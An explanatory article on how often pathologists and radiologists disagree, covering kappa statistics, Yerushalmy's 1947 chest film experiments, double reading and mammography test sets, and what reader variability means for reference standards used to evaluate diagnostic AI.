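# How often pathologists and radiologists disagree, and what that means for using their readings as the reference standard

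## Agreement, accuracy and reference standards

Pathologists are physicians who diagnose disease by examining cells and tissue, usually on a glass slide under a microscope. Radiologists do so using X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and other images of the inside of the body. Researchers in both fields call the person who interprets the slide or image the reader. Two readers often reach different conclusions about the same slide or scan, and one reader who looks at the same case twice will sometimes contradict their earlier opinion. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) traces the first documentation of these differences in radiology to the 1940s.

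Differences between readers matter beyond the individual patient because drug trials use expert readings to count tumours and relapses, and developers of AI systems score their software against such readings. Anyone who uses readings this way needs to know how much readers differ and what their differences mean.

### From appearance to category

To prepare a biopsy, laboratory staff preserve a small piece of tissue, embed it in wax, cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them so that the cell nuclei stand out. The pathologist studies the slices under a microscope or as a scanned image, judges the size and shape of the nuclei and the arrangement of the cells, and writes a diagnosis. A radiologist searches an image for abnormalities and then decides what they are. Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) separate these two steps in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, a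 review that draws on human radiology, because a reader can overlook a visible abnormality or see it and misinterpret it.

Pathologists and radiologists have to sort continuous variation into a few categories. The cells lining a milk duct in the breast can range from normal to plainly cancerous, with every degree of crowding and irregularity in between, but the pathologist has to report a benign change, atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer), carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the duct) or invasive cancer. A shadow on a chest film can have any density and any sharpness of outline, but the radiologist has to either report it as a nodule or leave it out. The categories exist because the next step is a choice among a few options, such as whether to operate.

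Most readers have little trouble classifying cases that fall clearly within one category, but a slight shift in what a reader notices, or in how much abnormality the reader requires, can change the classification of a borderline case. The rate of disagreement in any study therefore depends partly on how many borderline cases the investigators included.

### Differences between readers and within one reader

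Inter-reader variability is the difference between readers' interpretations of the same case, and intra-reader variability is the difference between one reader's separate readings of the same case. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a statistical guide for medical researchers, illustrates inter-reader variability with a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians each classify 20 fetal heart rate traces as normal or abnormal. Obstetrician A calls 6 traces abnormal and obstetrician E calls 12. A and C disagree about three traces, and C calls all three abnormal. Three traces are weak evidence, but one-sided disagreement like this suggests that C has a lower threshold for calling a trace abnormal, and the two could discuss and align their thresholds. Disagreements in both directions are harder to resolve.

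Investigators measure intra-reader variability by having a reader repeat the reading later under identical conditions. Studies of new equipment often produce a similar figure. In *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, sixteen pathologists diagnosed cases both through the microscope and on a screen, and a pathologist's two diagnoses agreed 93.9% of the time. The other 6% reflects both the change of medium and the pathologists' own inconsistency. Overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between microscope and screen, so probably much of the 6% comes from inconsistency, which also limits how often a colleague can agree with them.

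### Accuracy and the reference standard

Agreement is how well readings match each other, while accuracy is how well they match the patient's actual condition. Burti and colleagues similarly distinguish a discrepancy, where two interpretations differ, from an error, where an interpretation is wrong by an appropriate standard. They add that two readers who agree may be making the same mistake.

Disagreement between readers limits how accurate they can be on average, but readers who agree may still be wrong. Suppose two readers choose between "disease" and "no disease" and disagree on 20 of 100 cases. One of them is wrong in each of those 20, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. They may both be wrong in any number of the other 80.

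Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reports of diagnostic studies, defines this as the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015). Depending on the disease, it may be surgery, a tissue sample, years of follow-up or, where nothing better exists, expert opinion. The checklist reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard without error.

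Two proportions describe the performance of a test or a reader. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get a positive result, and specificity is the share of people without it who get a negative result. The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy applied the pair to chest films in 1947. A study of fatty tumours, *Can Experienced Observers Differentiate between Lipoma and Well-Differentiated Liposarcoma Using Only MRI?*, provides figures for both. A lipoma is harmless, and a well-differentiated liposarcoma is a slow-growing cancer that resembles it. Orthopaedic cancer specialists and radiologists chose between the two on MRI scans, and the researchers compared 600 of these readings with the pathologist's diagnosis, which served as the reference standard. Sensitivity for liposarcoma was 75% (217 of 290 readings) and specificity was 63% (196 of 310). Overall, 69% of the readings matched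 pathology.

Bossuyt and colleagues point out that both proportions vary with how patients present, which tests they have already had and how the reference standard is defined, so neither is a fixed property of the test.

Computer scientists usually call the answer key "ground truth", but medical guidance on AI now discourages the term. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, trace it to meteorology, where it meant what people observed directly on the ground rather than what instruments sensed from a distance. In AI work it typically means a label that an expert gave an image, and the expert may have been unsure. Tejani and colleagues want authors to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" or "gold standard", to discuss possible errors in the standard they chose, and to explain how they measured variability between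 and within labellers. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, have since adapted the STARD checklist to AI systems.

*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) defines a reference standard as either a widely accepted gold standard or a proxy that correlates closely with patient outcomes. Mermel argues that researchers who compare an AI system with anything less should report agreement and avoid the terms accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

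*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) covers 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the root tips of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was either a person's reading of the same image the system received or unclear, and only 17 included a figure for how well the labellers agreed. In human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray view found 27% of the lesions that tissue sections confirmed, while readers of a three-dimensional scan found 89%. Two dentists could therefore agree on every tooth in such an X-ray and still miss most of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary accept a same-image reference when a system's stated target is a finding on the image, such as a dark area at the root tip, but object when researchers describe the result as detection of disease.

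### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two readings fall in the same category. It is easy to understand, but some agreement would occur even if both readers assigned categories at random. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that subtracts this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

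A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. The agreement expected by chance is what the readers would reach if each kept their own overall rate of positive calls but assigned those calls to cases at random. Two invented sets of 100 cases illustrate the calculation.

| | Balanced set | Rare-disease set |
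|---|---|---|
| Both readers positive | 40 | 5 |
| Both readers negative | 40 | 75 |
| Only reader A positive | 10 | 10 |
| Only reader B positive | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the balanced set, each reader calls 50 cases positive. By chance, both would say positive in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and negative in another 25%, so expected agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the rare-disease set, each reader calls 15 cases positive and 85 negative. By chance, both would say positive in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and negative in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so expected agreement is 74.5% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

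Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The readers disagree on 20 cases in each set. Chance would produce 50 disagreements in the balanced set, so the readers disagree at 40% of the chance rate. In the rare-disease set chance would produce only 25.5, so they disagree at 78% of the chance rate. The low kappa in the rare-disease set reflects weaker agreement on positive cases. When reader A calls a case positive, reader B concurs in 40 of 50 cases in the balanced set but only 5 of 15 in the rare-disease set, where the 80% overall agreement comes almost entirely from cases both readers called negative.

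### Why kappas from different populations do not compare

The trouble starts when somebody reads the difference between 0.60 and 0.22 as a difference in skill. Take two readers who each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and suppose that their mistakes fall independently of one another. Move these same two readers between populations, and only the share of patients with the disease changes:

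| Patients with the disease | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

The readers are as accurate in the last row as in the first. Kappa is lower because, at a prevalence of 1%, most of their positive calls are false alarms, and two readers who make independent mistakes rarely raise the same false alarm. A kappa from a study collection in which half the cases have cancer is therefore not directly comparable with one from a screening programme in which fewer than one in a hundred do. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappa values from different studies can be compared only in broad terms.

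*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows that kappa can be low even when two raters usually agree. Two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and recommended for or against breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed in 53 cases (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because they agreed on "no" in only one case. When the researchers rearranged the counts so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

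Kappa also depends on how often each reader calls a case positive. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, constructed tables that all had 60% agreement. Kappa was 0.13 when the two readers called 60 and 70 of 100 cases positive, and 0.26 when they called 60 and 30 positive, so it was higher for the pair whose rates differed more.

Statisticians have proposed many replacements for kappa. The simplest, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus one. It gives 0.60 for both sets of 100 cases above, which removes the paradox but hides how seldom the readers of the rare-disease set agreed on a positive. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, together with a chart of the table. Kowalska and colleagues keep kappa and report the other figures beside it, which seems safer. If a paper prints the full table of counts, readers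 can calculate whichever index they trust.

Even when kappa measures agreement well, it does not measure accuracy, but comparing the two can reveal shared mistakes. In the MRI study of fatty tumours, kappa between readers was 0.63. If the readers had made their mistakes independently, a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 63% would have produced a kappa of only about 0.15. Many of the readers evidently made the same mistakes on the same tumours, so a vote among them would have corrected few of those errors.

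### Ordered categories, more than two readers, and verbal labels

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. That suits a choice between two answers, but many medical scales are ordered, and a reader who says "probable" when a colleague says "certain" disagrees less than one who says "unlikely". For such scales, Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968, which gives partial credit when two readings are close (Banerjee 1999, *Beyond kappa*).

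Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near-agreement, and the result depends on how much credit the investigator chooses to give. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed two neurologists who had sorted 149 patients in Winnipeg into certain, probable, possible and unlikely multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 64 patients, or 43%, and were one step apart for another 64. Unweighted kappa for these counts is 0.21. It is 0.38 with linear weights, where credit falls in equal steps as the categories grow further apart, and 0.52 with quadratic weights, where the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Kappa also tends to rise when an analyst combines neighbouring categories on an ordered scale, according to the University of York's *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen’s Kappa*.

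With more than two readers, investigators must first decide whether to define agreement as unanimity, a majority, or the average agreement over all pairs of readers. Vanbelle and colleagues report that most choose the average over pairs. Fleiss's kappa extends the chance correction to any fixed number of readings per case, but it ignores the order of the categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with ordered or numerical scales, and it can be used when some readers skipped cases.

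Researchers often translate the resulting number into a word. The words come from the same paper by Landis and Koch, who called values below zero "poor", zero to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the two neurologists. The labels also have every weakness of the number itself. With the same 80% agreement, the balanced set is labelled "moderate" and the rare-disease set "fair", and changing the weights moves the neurologists from "fair" to "moderate".

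*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* advises against such tables altogether because how much agreement is enough depends on what the measurement is used for. Agreement of 0.70 might be enough for measuring recreational runners' pulses after a race. If obstetricians reading fetal heart traces had the same level of agreement, some women could receive unnecessary treatment and others could miss treatment they need.

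## The chest film experiments of the 1940s and 1950s

### Four kinds of film, five readers

By the mid-1940s, health services in many countries were X-raying the chests of whole populations to find tuberculosis in people who felt well. Small films made this affordable. The operator photographed the image on a fluorescent screen instead of exposing a full-size sheet, and the resulting photofluorogram could be as small as 35 millimetres. According to *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), a history of the period, the US Veterans Administration faced the question of which kind of film led to the fewest missed cases and false alarms as its files of soldiers' films grew. Three chest specialists and two radiologists studied the question with the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy. The team, with Carl Birkelo as first author, reported its results in the *Journal of the American Medical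 Association* in 1947.

*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) set out the design and a fuller analysis later that year. The team X-rayed everyone in one Veterans Administration institution four times in succession: on 35-mm film, on a pair of 4 × 10 inch stereo images, on a 14 × 17 inch paper negative, and on 14 × 17 inch celluloid, the usual hospital film. The five readers met several times beforehand to agree on terms and try out a common method. Each then read all four sets alone, one set at a time, and marked which people had X-ray evidence suggesting tuberculosis. Two to three months later, they read the celluloid set again. This produced 25 complete sets of readings of 1,256 people.

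No kind of film proved better than the others, but the readers differed widely. On the celluloid films, one reader called fewer than 60 people positive and another called 100. The counts below come from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's discussion of Yerushalmy's paper in the same journal issue.

| Readers who called the celluloid film positive | Films |
|---|---|
| None | 1,125 |
| One | 47 |
| Two | 23 |
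| Three | 17 |
| Four | 17 |
| All five | 27 |

Of the 131 films that at least one reader called positive, all five readers called only 27 positive. Across all films, any two readers gave the same answer 96% of the time on average, but mostly because both called the film clear. When one reader called a film positive, a second reader agreed 64% of the time. Kappa averages 0.62 across pairs of readers.

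The readers were specialists, had agreed on definitions, and knew that someone would compare their answers, all advantages that a screening service would lack. But most of the abnormalities were faint. Weber, the head of the US Public Health Service's tuberculosis division, stressed in the editorial *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (1947) that the lesions were subtle and small, and that X-ray films show almost all gross disease. Weber nevertheless concluded that the problem lay in "film reading" and not in the quality or size of the film.

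### Reader N

Yerushalmy used one of the five, reader N, to show how easily an investigator could have missed this. Suppose the team had followed the normal procedure of hiring a single expert and taking celluloid as the standard. Reader N called 59 people positive on celluloid, but he failed to call tuberculosis in 27% of them on the 35-mm films, 30% on the stereo films and 24% on the paper negatives. The team would naturally have concluded that all three cheaper techniques miss about a quarter of cases, and that paper is slightly better than the other two.

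But reader N had also read the celluloid films twice. Of the people he called positive on the second reading, he had missed 22% on the first. So most of the apparent loss from switching film would have appeared without the switch. The ranking of the techniques also varied among readers. Two of the other readers did best on 35-mm film, one did best on the stereo images, and one scored the same on all three.

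Reader N may have been even less consistent than his 22% suggests, because a reader who remembers his earlier decisions will look more consistent than he is. Lysen recounts that, a decade later, doctors reading miners' films for Britain's National Coal Board remembered some of them after several months, especially the doubtful ones.

### Finding a standard without a standard

Yerushalmy called the problem a "vicious circle". To measure how many cases a technique misses, an investigator must know which people have the disease, and the only way to find out is to use one of the techniques. Investigators usually get around this by treating one technique as the standard. This assumes the standard is always right, so a better technique is scored as wrong wherever it corrects the standard's mistakes. Differences between readers made the problem worse, because the investigator also needed a standard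 reader.

Yerushalmy first addressed this problem with what he called "group opinion". He counted a person as positive if at least three of the five readers called the celluloid film positive, which gave 61 people. A technique missed one of them if at least three readers called its film negative. By this test, each of the three cheaper techniques missed 10%. The vote removed most of the individual inconsistency, but Yerushalmy warned against reading the result as "90% as good as celluloid", because the celluloid readings had themselves determined who counted as positive. A second majority vote on the same celluloid films would probably not have identified exactly the same 61 people.

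To do without a standard film, he separated mistakes made by the reader from those caused by the film. A reader can overlook or misjudge a shadow that is plainly on the film, or the film can be misleading because a rib hides the lesion or an artefact imitates one. More readings help identify the reader's mistakes. If a reader calls someone negative on celluloid and positive on 35-mm film, the usual procedure counts this as a false positive for the small film. But if the same reader then looks at the celluloid again and calls it positive, the original celluloid reading was probably the mistake. Mistakes caused by the film can be found by comparing more techniques. When readers consistently see nothing on celluloid but see a shadow on two other films, it is more likely that the celluloid failed to show a lesion, since a false shadow would rarely appear on both of the others.

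Yerushalmy therefore gave every reading equal weight and counted how many of each person's 20 first readings (five readers, four films) were positive.

| Positive readings out of 20 | People | 35-mm | Stereo | Paper | Celluloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 994 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 171 | 109 | 90 | 49 | 50 |
| 6 to 10 | 29 | 54 | 54 | 58 | 47 |
| 11 to 19 | 41 | 154 | 154 | 154 | 145 |
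| 20 | 21 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

The last four columns give the number of positive readings that each kind of film contributed. Yerushalmy counted people as positive if they had a majority of positive readings, 11 or more, and 62 people did. With five readers, each technique could have had at most 310 positive readings on those 62 people. The three cheaper techniques each had 259 and celluloid had 250. He admitted that the cutoff was arbitrary, but lowering it to six changed nothing important. In the row for people with one to five positive readings, however, the two small formats had about twice as many positive readings as the two large ones. Most of these were probably false positives, but Yerushalmy left that question for another paper.

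Voting across techniques could still be biased against celluloid. If only celluloid could show some type of lesion, people with that lesion would collect at most five positive readings and be classed as negative. To look for such people, Yerushalmy counted those who had fewer than 11 positive readings in total but three or more on a single technique. He found nine for 35-mm film, nine for stereo, eight for paper and only four for celluloid. One of the four, case 542, had four positive readings on celluloid, three on 35-mm film, two on stereo and none on paper. Case 939 was nearly the reverse, with four positive readings on paper and a celluloid film that failed to show the lesion. When radiologists reviewed all the films of both people, they agreed that both were positive and attributed the discrepancies to the position of the patient or the film itself. Five experts voting on case 939's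 celluloid film alone would have confidently classed a positive person as negative.

### A model of easy and hard cases

Finally, Yerushalmy tested whether a simple model could explain the misses. If every reading of a positive person had the same chance of a miss, the number of positive readings per person should follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. It did not, because 21 people had all 20 readings positive, far more than a miss rate above 20% could produce. Yerushalmy therefore assumed that these 21 people had lesions too obvious for anyone to miss on any film, and that readers missed the other positive people with the same probability on every reading. The best fit had 41 people in this second group and a miss rate of 27.6%. That gave a total of 62 positive people, the same number he had already obtained by majority vote.

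The model's fit was acceptable (P = 0.18). Most of the misfit was among people with 18 or 19 positive readings, where the model predicted about two people and there were six. One would expect this if lesions ranged continuously from faint to obvious instead of falling into two groups.

Neyman analysed the same readings differently. He divided people into healthy, moderately affected and heavily affected, assumed that readers never missed the heavily affected, and estimated the rest from how many of the five readers called each film positive. By his estimates, a reader using any of the three larger formats called a healthy person's film negative 99.2% of the time but caught a moderate lesion only 53.9% of the time. A positive reading therefore deserved to be taken seriously, but a single negative reading did little to rule out a moderate lesion.

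The same experiment thus gave a miss rate of 28% or 46% for the less obvious cases, depending on the method. Neyman explained that Yerushalmy, to keep out false positives, had counted only people with at least 11 positive readings, which also removed the faintest true lesions, the ones readers missed most often. No choice of cut-off is neutral, because a stricter definition of disease makes readers look better. Neyman's method avoids the cut-off but has to assume that all five readers were equally good and reacted to the same details. The model passed its statistical test, but this assumption is hard to reconcile with one reader calling nearly twice as many films positive as another. Later statisticians developed the approach further, most notably Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, whose 1979 model gives each reader separate error rates. Walter and Irwig, reviewing such methods, warn that treating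 one observer, such as a senior clinician, as error-free biases the estimated error rates of all the others.

These experiments did not establish who had tuberculosis. Yerushalmy defined a positive person as one with X-ray evidence *suggestive* of the disease, and his analysis used no laboratory tests or follow-up. Agreement among readers across several films is good evidence that a shadow was really there but much weaker evidence of what caused it, since the scar of an old infection could also get 20 positive readings out of 20. Neyman wrote that his figures concerned whatever led readers to call a film positive. That was probably tuberculosis, but this could not be confirmed from the statistics. The figures also described readers and films rather than patients, so a chest with a lesion behind a rib on every film would count as healthy.

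### Garland's percentages

Henry Garland, a San Francisco radiologist, took these results to the wider profession. In *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures*, Garland (1949) reported that the board's members had been astonished to find that they disagreed with their colleagues, and with their own earlier readings, over apparently simple films. He gathered similar results from other parts of medicine. In one study, five paediatricians judging which children were malnourished agreed on only 7%, and in another, 28% of the results from 59 hospital laboratories were wrong.

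Ten years later, *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1959) gave the figures that radiologists still quote. Experienced readers missed about 30% of the films that showed evidence of disease, wrongly called about 2% of clear films positive, and disagreed with themselves about 20% of the time. The 1947 experiment and some of the studies that Garland collected, which date from the 1930s, came earlier, although *In the Literature* (Shore, 2007), a summary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, credits Garland's article as the first to reveal how often physicians are inaccurate.

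The 30% is easy to misuse because it is a share of positive films only. Garland gave the example of a set of 100 films, 10 of which show disease, and a reader who misses three of those 10 and wrongly calls two of the other 90 positive. The reader has made five mistakes in 100 films, an error rate of 5%, but has missed three of the 10 positive films, an error rate of 30%. Garland also added the two error rates, 3 in 10 and 2 in 90, to get a combined rate of about 32%. This is harder to defend, because the fractions have different denominators and their sum is not a share of anything. Modern estimates for everyday practice divide by all examinations and come to only a few percent.

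According to Lysen's summary, readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. For the 1947 films, the 20% cannot be a share of all films. No reader called more than 100 of the 1,256 films positive on the first reading. A reader who called 100 positive on both occasions could contradict himself on at most 200 films, or 16%, and only if the two lists had no film in common. The 20% makes sense as a share of positives, like reader N's 22%. Likewise, on the counts above, the five readers disagreed with a colleague's positive call 36% of the time, which is close to the "about a third" that became common knowledge.

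Radiologists did not welcome these results. One professor of radiology, a friend of Garland's, hoped he would stop such investigations because they were so bad for morale. Others told him that the results did not apply to their daily work, where they would do better than those busy investigators. Yet Lysen finds that radiology gained its reputation for error largely because radiologists could measure their errors. Any number of people can reread the same film, while a patient's history or physical examination changes with each attempt.

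### Rereading 208,555 survey films

The five experts read films from one institution. Enterline and Kordan (1958), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Mass Surveys for Tuberculosis and Heart Disease*, had other physicians reread 208,555 films from community surveys in Los Angeles and Dallas, three to five years after the surveys ended. These readers were trained to read survey films but were not qualified radiologists, which made them closer than the five experts to the people who did such work every day.

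The original readers had called 7,644 films positive, and the new readers called 7,612 positive. The totals differ by less than half a percent, but only 3,974 films were called positive both times. That is 52% of the original positives and 35% of all films called positive at least once.

Yerushalmy had already pointed out in 1947 that a survey measuring how common a disease is can tolerate a good deal of reader error, because missed cases and false alarms partly cancel in the total. A survey meant to find the people who have the disease cannot tolerate that much error, because a false alarm in one person does not make up for a missed case in another. Anyone who had compared only the Los Angeles and Dallas readers' totals would have judged them almost perfectly consistent.

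Kordan, a radiologist, then reviewed the films that only one group had called positive. He confirmed 87% of those from the first reading and 85% of those from the second that he was able to review. By his reading, most of the disagreements were misses rather than false alarms. But he knew that one of two readers had already called each film positive, which probably inclined him to agree. He did not know which reading it was, so this bias should affect the comparison between the two groups less than it affects the percentages themselves.

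The two groups of readers also noticed somewhat different things. Among the Dallas films that Kordan judged tuberculous, half of those positive only on the first reading showed a tuberculoma, a rounded mass left by the infection, compared with 27% of those positive only on the second. Probably the original readers were looking harder for tuberculomas, or the later readers dismissed them. A difference in overall caution would not produce this pattern, since both groups called nearly the same number of films positive.

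Enterline and Kordan used the disagreements for a different purpose, to compare death rates between people whose abnormalities the first reading had found and those it had missed. Deliberately not telling people they had disease would have been unethical, but the first readers had accidentally done something similar. People whose abnormality was caught only on the second reading had received a letter saying that their film looked satisfactory, while those whose abnormality was caught only on the first had gone on to further examination. Over roughly two and a half to four and a half years, the death rate adjusted for age, sex and race was 3.13% among the tuberculosis suspects the survey had found and 4.73% among those it had missed.

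The difference in deaths among tuberculosis suspects is weak evidence that missing an abnormal film leads to deaths. It was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (P = 0.026), and only one of the 97 deaths in this group had tuberculosis as its recorded cause. About two-thirds were from heart and circulatory disease. Further examination may have led to treatment for other conditions, or the two groups may have differed in ways that Kordan's review did not capture. For people with suspected heart disease, the difference was smaller (7.16% against 8.39%) and could easily have been due to chance.

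### Coal miners' lungs

Coal miners can develop pneumoconiosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by inhaled dust. British law compensated those whose disease was "certifiable", so the reading of a chest film could decide whether a miner in south Wales received money. According to Lysen, Fletcher and Oldham studied survey films of Welsh miners in 1949 and found that readers could not agree on which films were normal and which showed certifiable disease. Researchers in France, Belgium and the Netherlands had the same problem, and they and their British colleagues proposed a joint meeting to begin a standard international classification of chest films.

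Yerushalmy accepted the readers' disagreements and used votes and probabilities to judge the films despite them, whereas the pneumoconiosis researchers tried to reduce disagreement at its source by agreeing where one category ended and the next began. Shared categories can align readers' thresholds, but they cannot help a reader who never notices the shadow. The five readers of 1947 had agreed on their terms before they started, yet they disagreed on 104 of the 131 films that at least one of them called positive.

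### Double reading

Yerushalmy's experiment also suggested a remedy for missed shadows. If each reader misses a faint lesion 28% of the time, and the misses are independent, two readers will both miss it about 8% of the time. Weber's editorial passed on the suggestion that at least two people read every survey film independently, and by 1949 Yerushalmy was recommending this for all photofluorograms.

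Double reading also raises more false alarms if a positive call by either reader is enough to recall the patient. In a rough calculation from Neyman's estimates, about 67 of the 1,256 people in the experiment had moderate lesions, of which one reader would miss 31 and two readers would miss 14. Among the 1,163 healthy people, one reader would raise about 9 false alarms and two readers about 19. Double reading would therefore find 17 more people with lesions, but it would also take twice the reading time. This is worthwhile if missing a case of an infectious disease does much more harm than a second X-ray. Yerushalmy argued that double reading was also cheaper, because a missed case cost far more than another reading. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of double reading, because a lesion that is hard for one reader to see is usually hard for the other.

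Yerushalmy and colleagues found in 1950 that a second reading of survey films reduced errors. Groth-Petersen and colleagues in Denmark reached a similar conclusion in 1952. The Dutch researcher W. A. Griep reported in 1955 that two inexperienced readers together could match two experienced ones, though his test involved only five readers. Lysen finds that studies in other countries mostly agreed. Yet in 1955 two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that their country still neglected the main conclusion of the first paper, almost nine years after it appeared.

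Lysen offers several explanations, described as speculation, for why double reading did not become routine. The most obvious is the extra work. An American radiologist remarked in 1969 that double reading had never seemed economically feasible in routine practice. Another is professional standing. Double reading required more readers, and the cheapest were technicians, many of them women, or physicians with brief training. Cervical cancer screening relied on a largely female workforce trained to sort slides, but radiologists insisted that interpreting X-rays was work for a medical specialist.

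Lysen thinks the most basic explanation is that the experiments did not resemble radiologists' ordinary work. Readers had to judge each film alone and forget it before the next reading, whereas in practice they showed a film to a colleague when they were unsure of it. Researchers at the National Coal Board, who had planned two readings by one doctor and a third by another, conceded that their model did not realistically describe how doctors read films. Studies of the time suggested that discussing a film together reduced inconsistency more than separate readings did, and "conference reading" gradually became part of the routine. On this account, radiologists dealt with the problem informally rather than ignoring it. That is plausible for doubtful films, but readers had no reason to discuss a film that looked clear to them. The Los Angeles and Dallas readers passed thousands of films as normal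 that other physicians later called abnormal.

Double reading became established where screening programmes paid for it. Kim and Kim argued for it in *A study on reliability of roentgenographic interpretation*, using 1,394,581 survey films from South Korea from 1969 to 1971. By then the mass tuberculosis campaigns were losing support. The World Health Organization advised against mass chest filming in 1974 as poor value for money, and did not recommend chest X-rays for finding tuberculosis in people without symptoms again until 2016, according to *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam*.

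Double reading was adopted mainly in breast screening. According to *Screening mammography*, a Danish study of double reading, European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently and estimate that this raises sensitivity by 5 to 15%. Japan's lung cancer guidelines require two physicians to read each chest film, at least one of them an expert. The shortage of readers that held back double reading in the 1950s persists, and researchers in Ishikawa prefecture have used 320,329 double-read chest examinations to test whether software could replace the first physician (*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*).

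## Test-set studies of radiologists

Yerushalmy's five readers all read the same films, so the differences between them could not come from the patients. But nobody knew which of those patients had tuberculosis. In a test-set study, investigators collect cases whose outcome they know from a biopsy or years of follow-up, remove the names and original reports, and give all the cases to every reader. They can then count how often readers agree and how often each one is right. Where they have no biopsy or follow-up, they have to rely on the opinion of an expert panel.

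A small lapse can spoil a test-set study. *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994), a Yale medical thesis, reviews earlier tests of mammogram readers. In a Canadian test from 1982, two of the nine radiologists had each chosen half of the 100 films, so they were not blind to which women had cancer. The investigators also dropped every film that any reader considered technically inadequate, and one reader rejected 18. In Turin, eight radiologists read 45 cases twice, two years apart, but they learned the answers in between.

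### Ten radiologists and 150 mammograms

Howard worked on the test that Elmore and colleagues (1994) published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the thesis contains the detailed results. The team drew its films from about 4,000 mammograms that Yale-New Haven Hospital took in 1987. They sampled at random within three groups defined by the hospital's original reading: 54 normal films, 61 with a probably benign abnormality and 35 suspicious for cancer. In 27 of the 150 women, a biopsy or operation had confirmed breast cancer within three years. The other 123 had a normal or probably benign mammogram in 1990 and reported no breast cancer in between.

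The ten radiologists had practised for a median of 12 years and read between 200 and 6,000 mammograms a year. They did not know the research question or the number of cancers. Each radiologist read the original films independently, put each woman into one of four categories (normal, probably benign, indeterminate or suspicious for cancer) and recommended what to do next.

One radiologist called 16% of the women normal and another called 61% normal. The ten radiologists recommended biopsy for between 9% and 31% of the women. All ten chose the same category for only nine women.

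For the median pair of radiologists, weighted agreement was 78% and weighted kappa was 0.47. The 78% is higher than the rate of exact agreement because the weights gave about two-thirds credit to readings one category apart and one-third credit to readings two apart. Howard worked through one pair with almost exactly these median values. The two radiologists chose the same category for 71 of the 150 women, or 47%. They were one category apart on 60 women and two apart on 17. For the other two women, one radiologist said "normal" and the other "suspicious for cancer".

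Howard also scored each radiologist against the known outcomes. Immediate workup here means extra mammogram views, ultrasound or biopsy.

| Radiologist | Cancers called "suspicious" | Women with cancer recommended for immediate workup | Women without cancer recommended for immediate workup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 93% | 57% |
| B | 74% | 93% | 65% |
| C | 74% | 96% | 40% |
| D | 74% | 96% | 64% |
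| E | 70% | 89% | 41% |
| F | 70% | 85% | 44% |
| G | 59% | 78% | 30% |
| H | 56% | 81% | 38% |
| I | 44% | 85% | 45% |
| J | 37% | 74% | 11% |

Radiologist J's sensitivity is 37% if only "suspicious for cancer" counts as positive, but 74% if any recommendation for immediate workup counts. The higher figure is closer to what would have happened to the patients, since a woman whose film J called indeterminate would still have had more tests. Reports of sensitivity from a test like this need to state which readings counted as positive.

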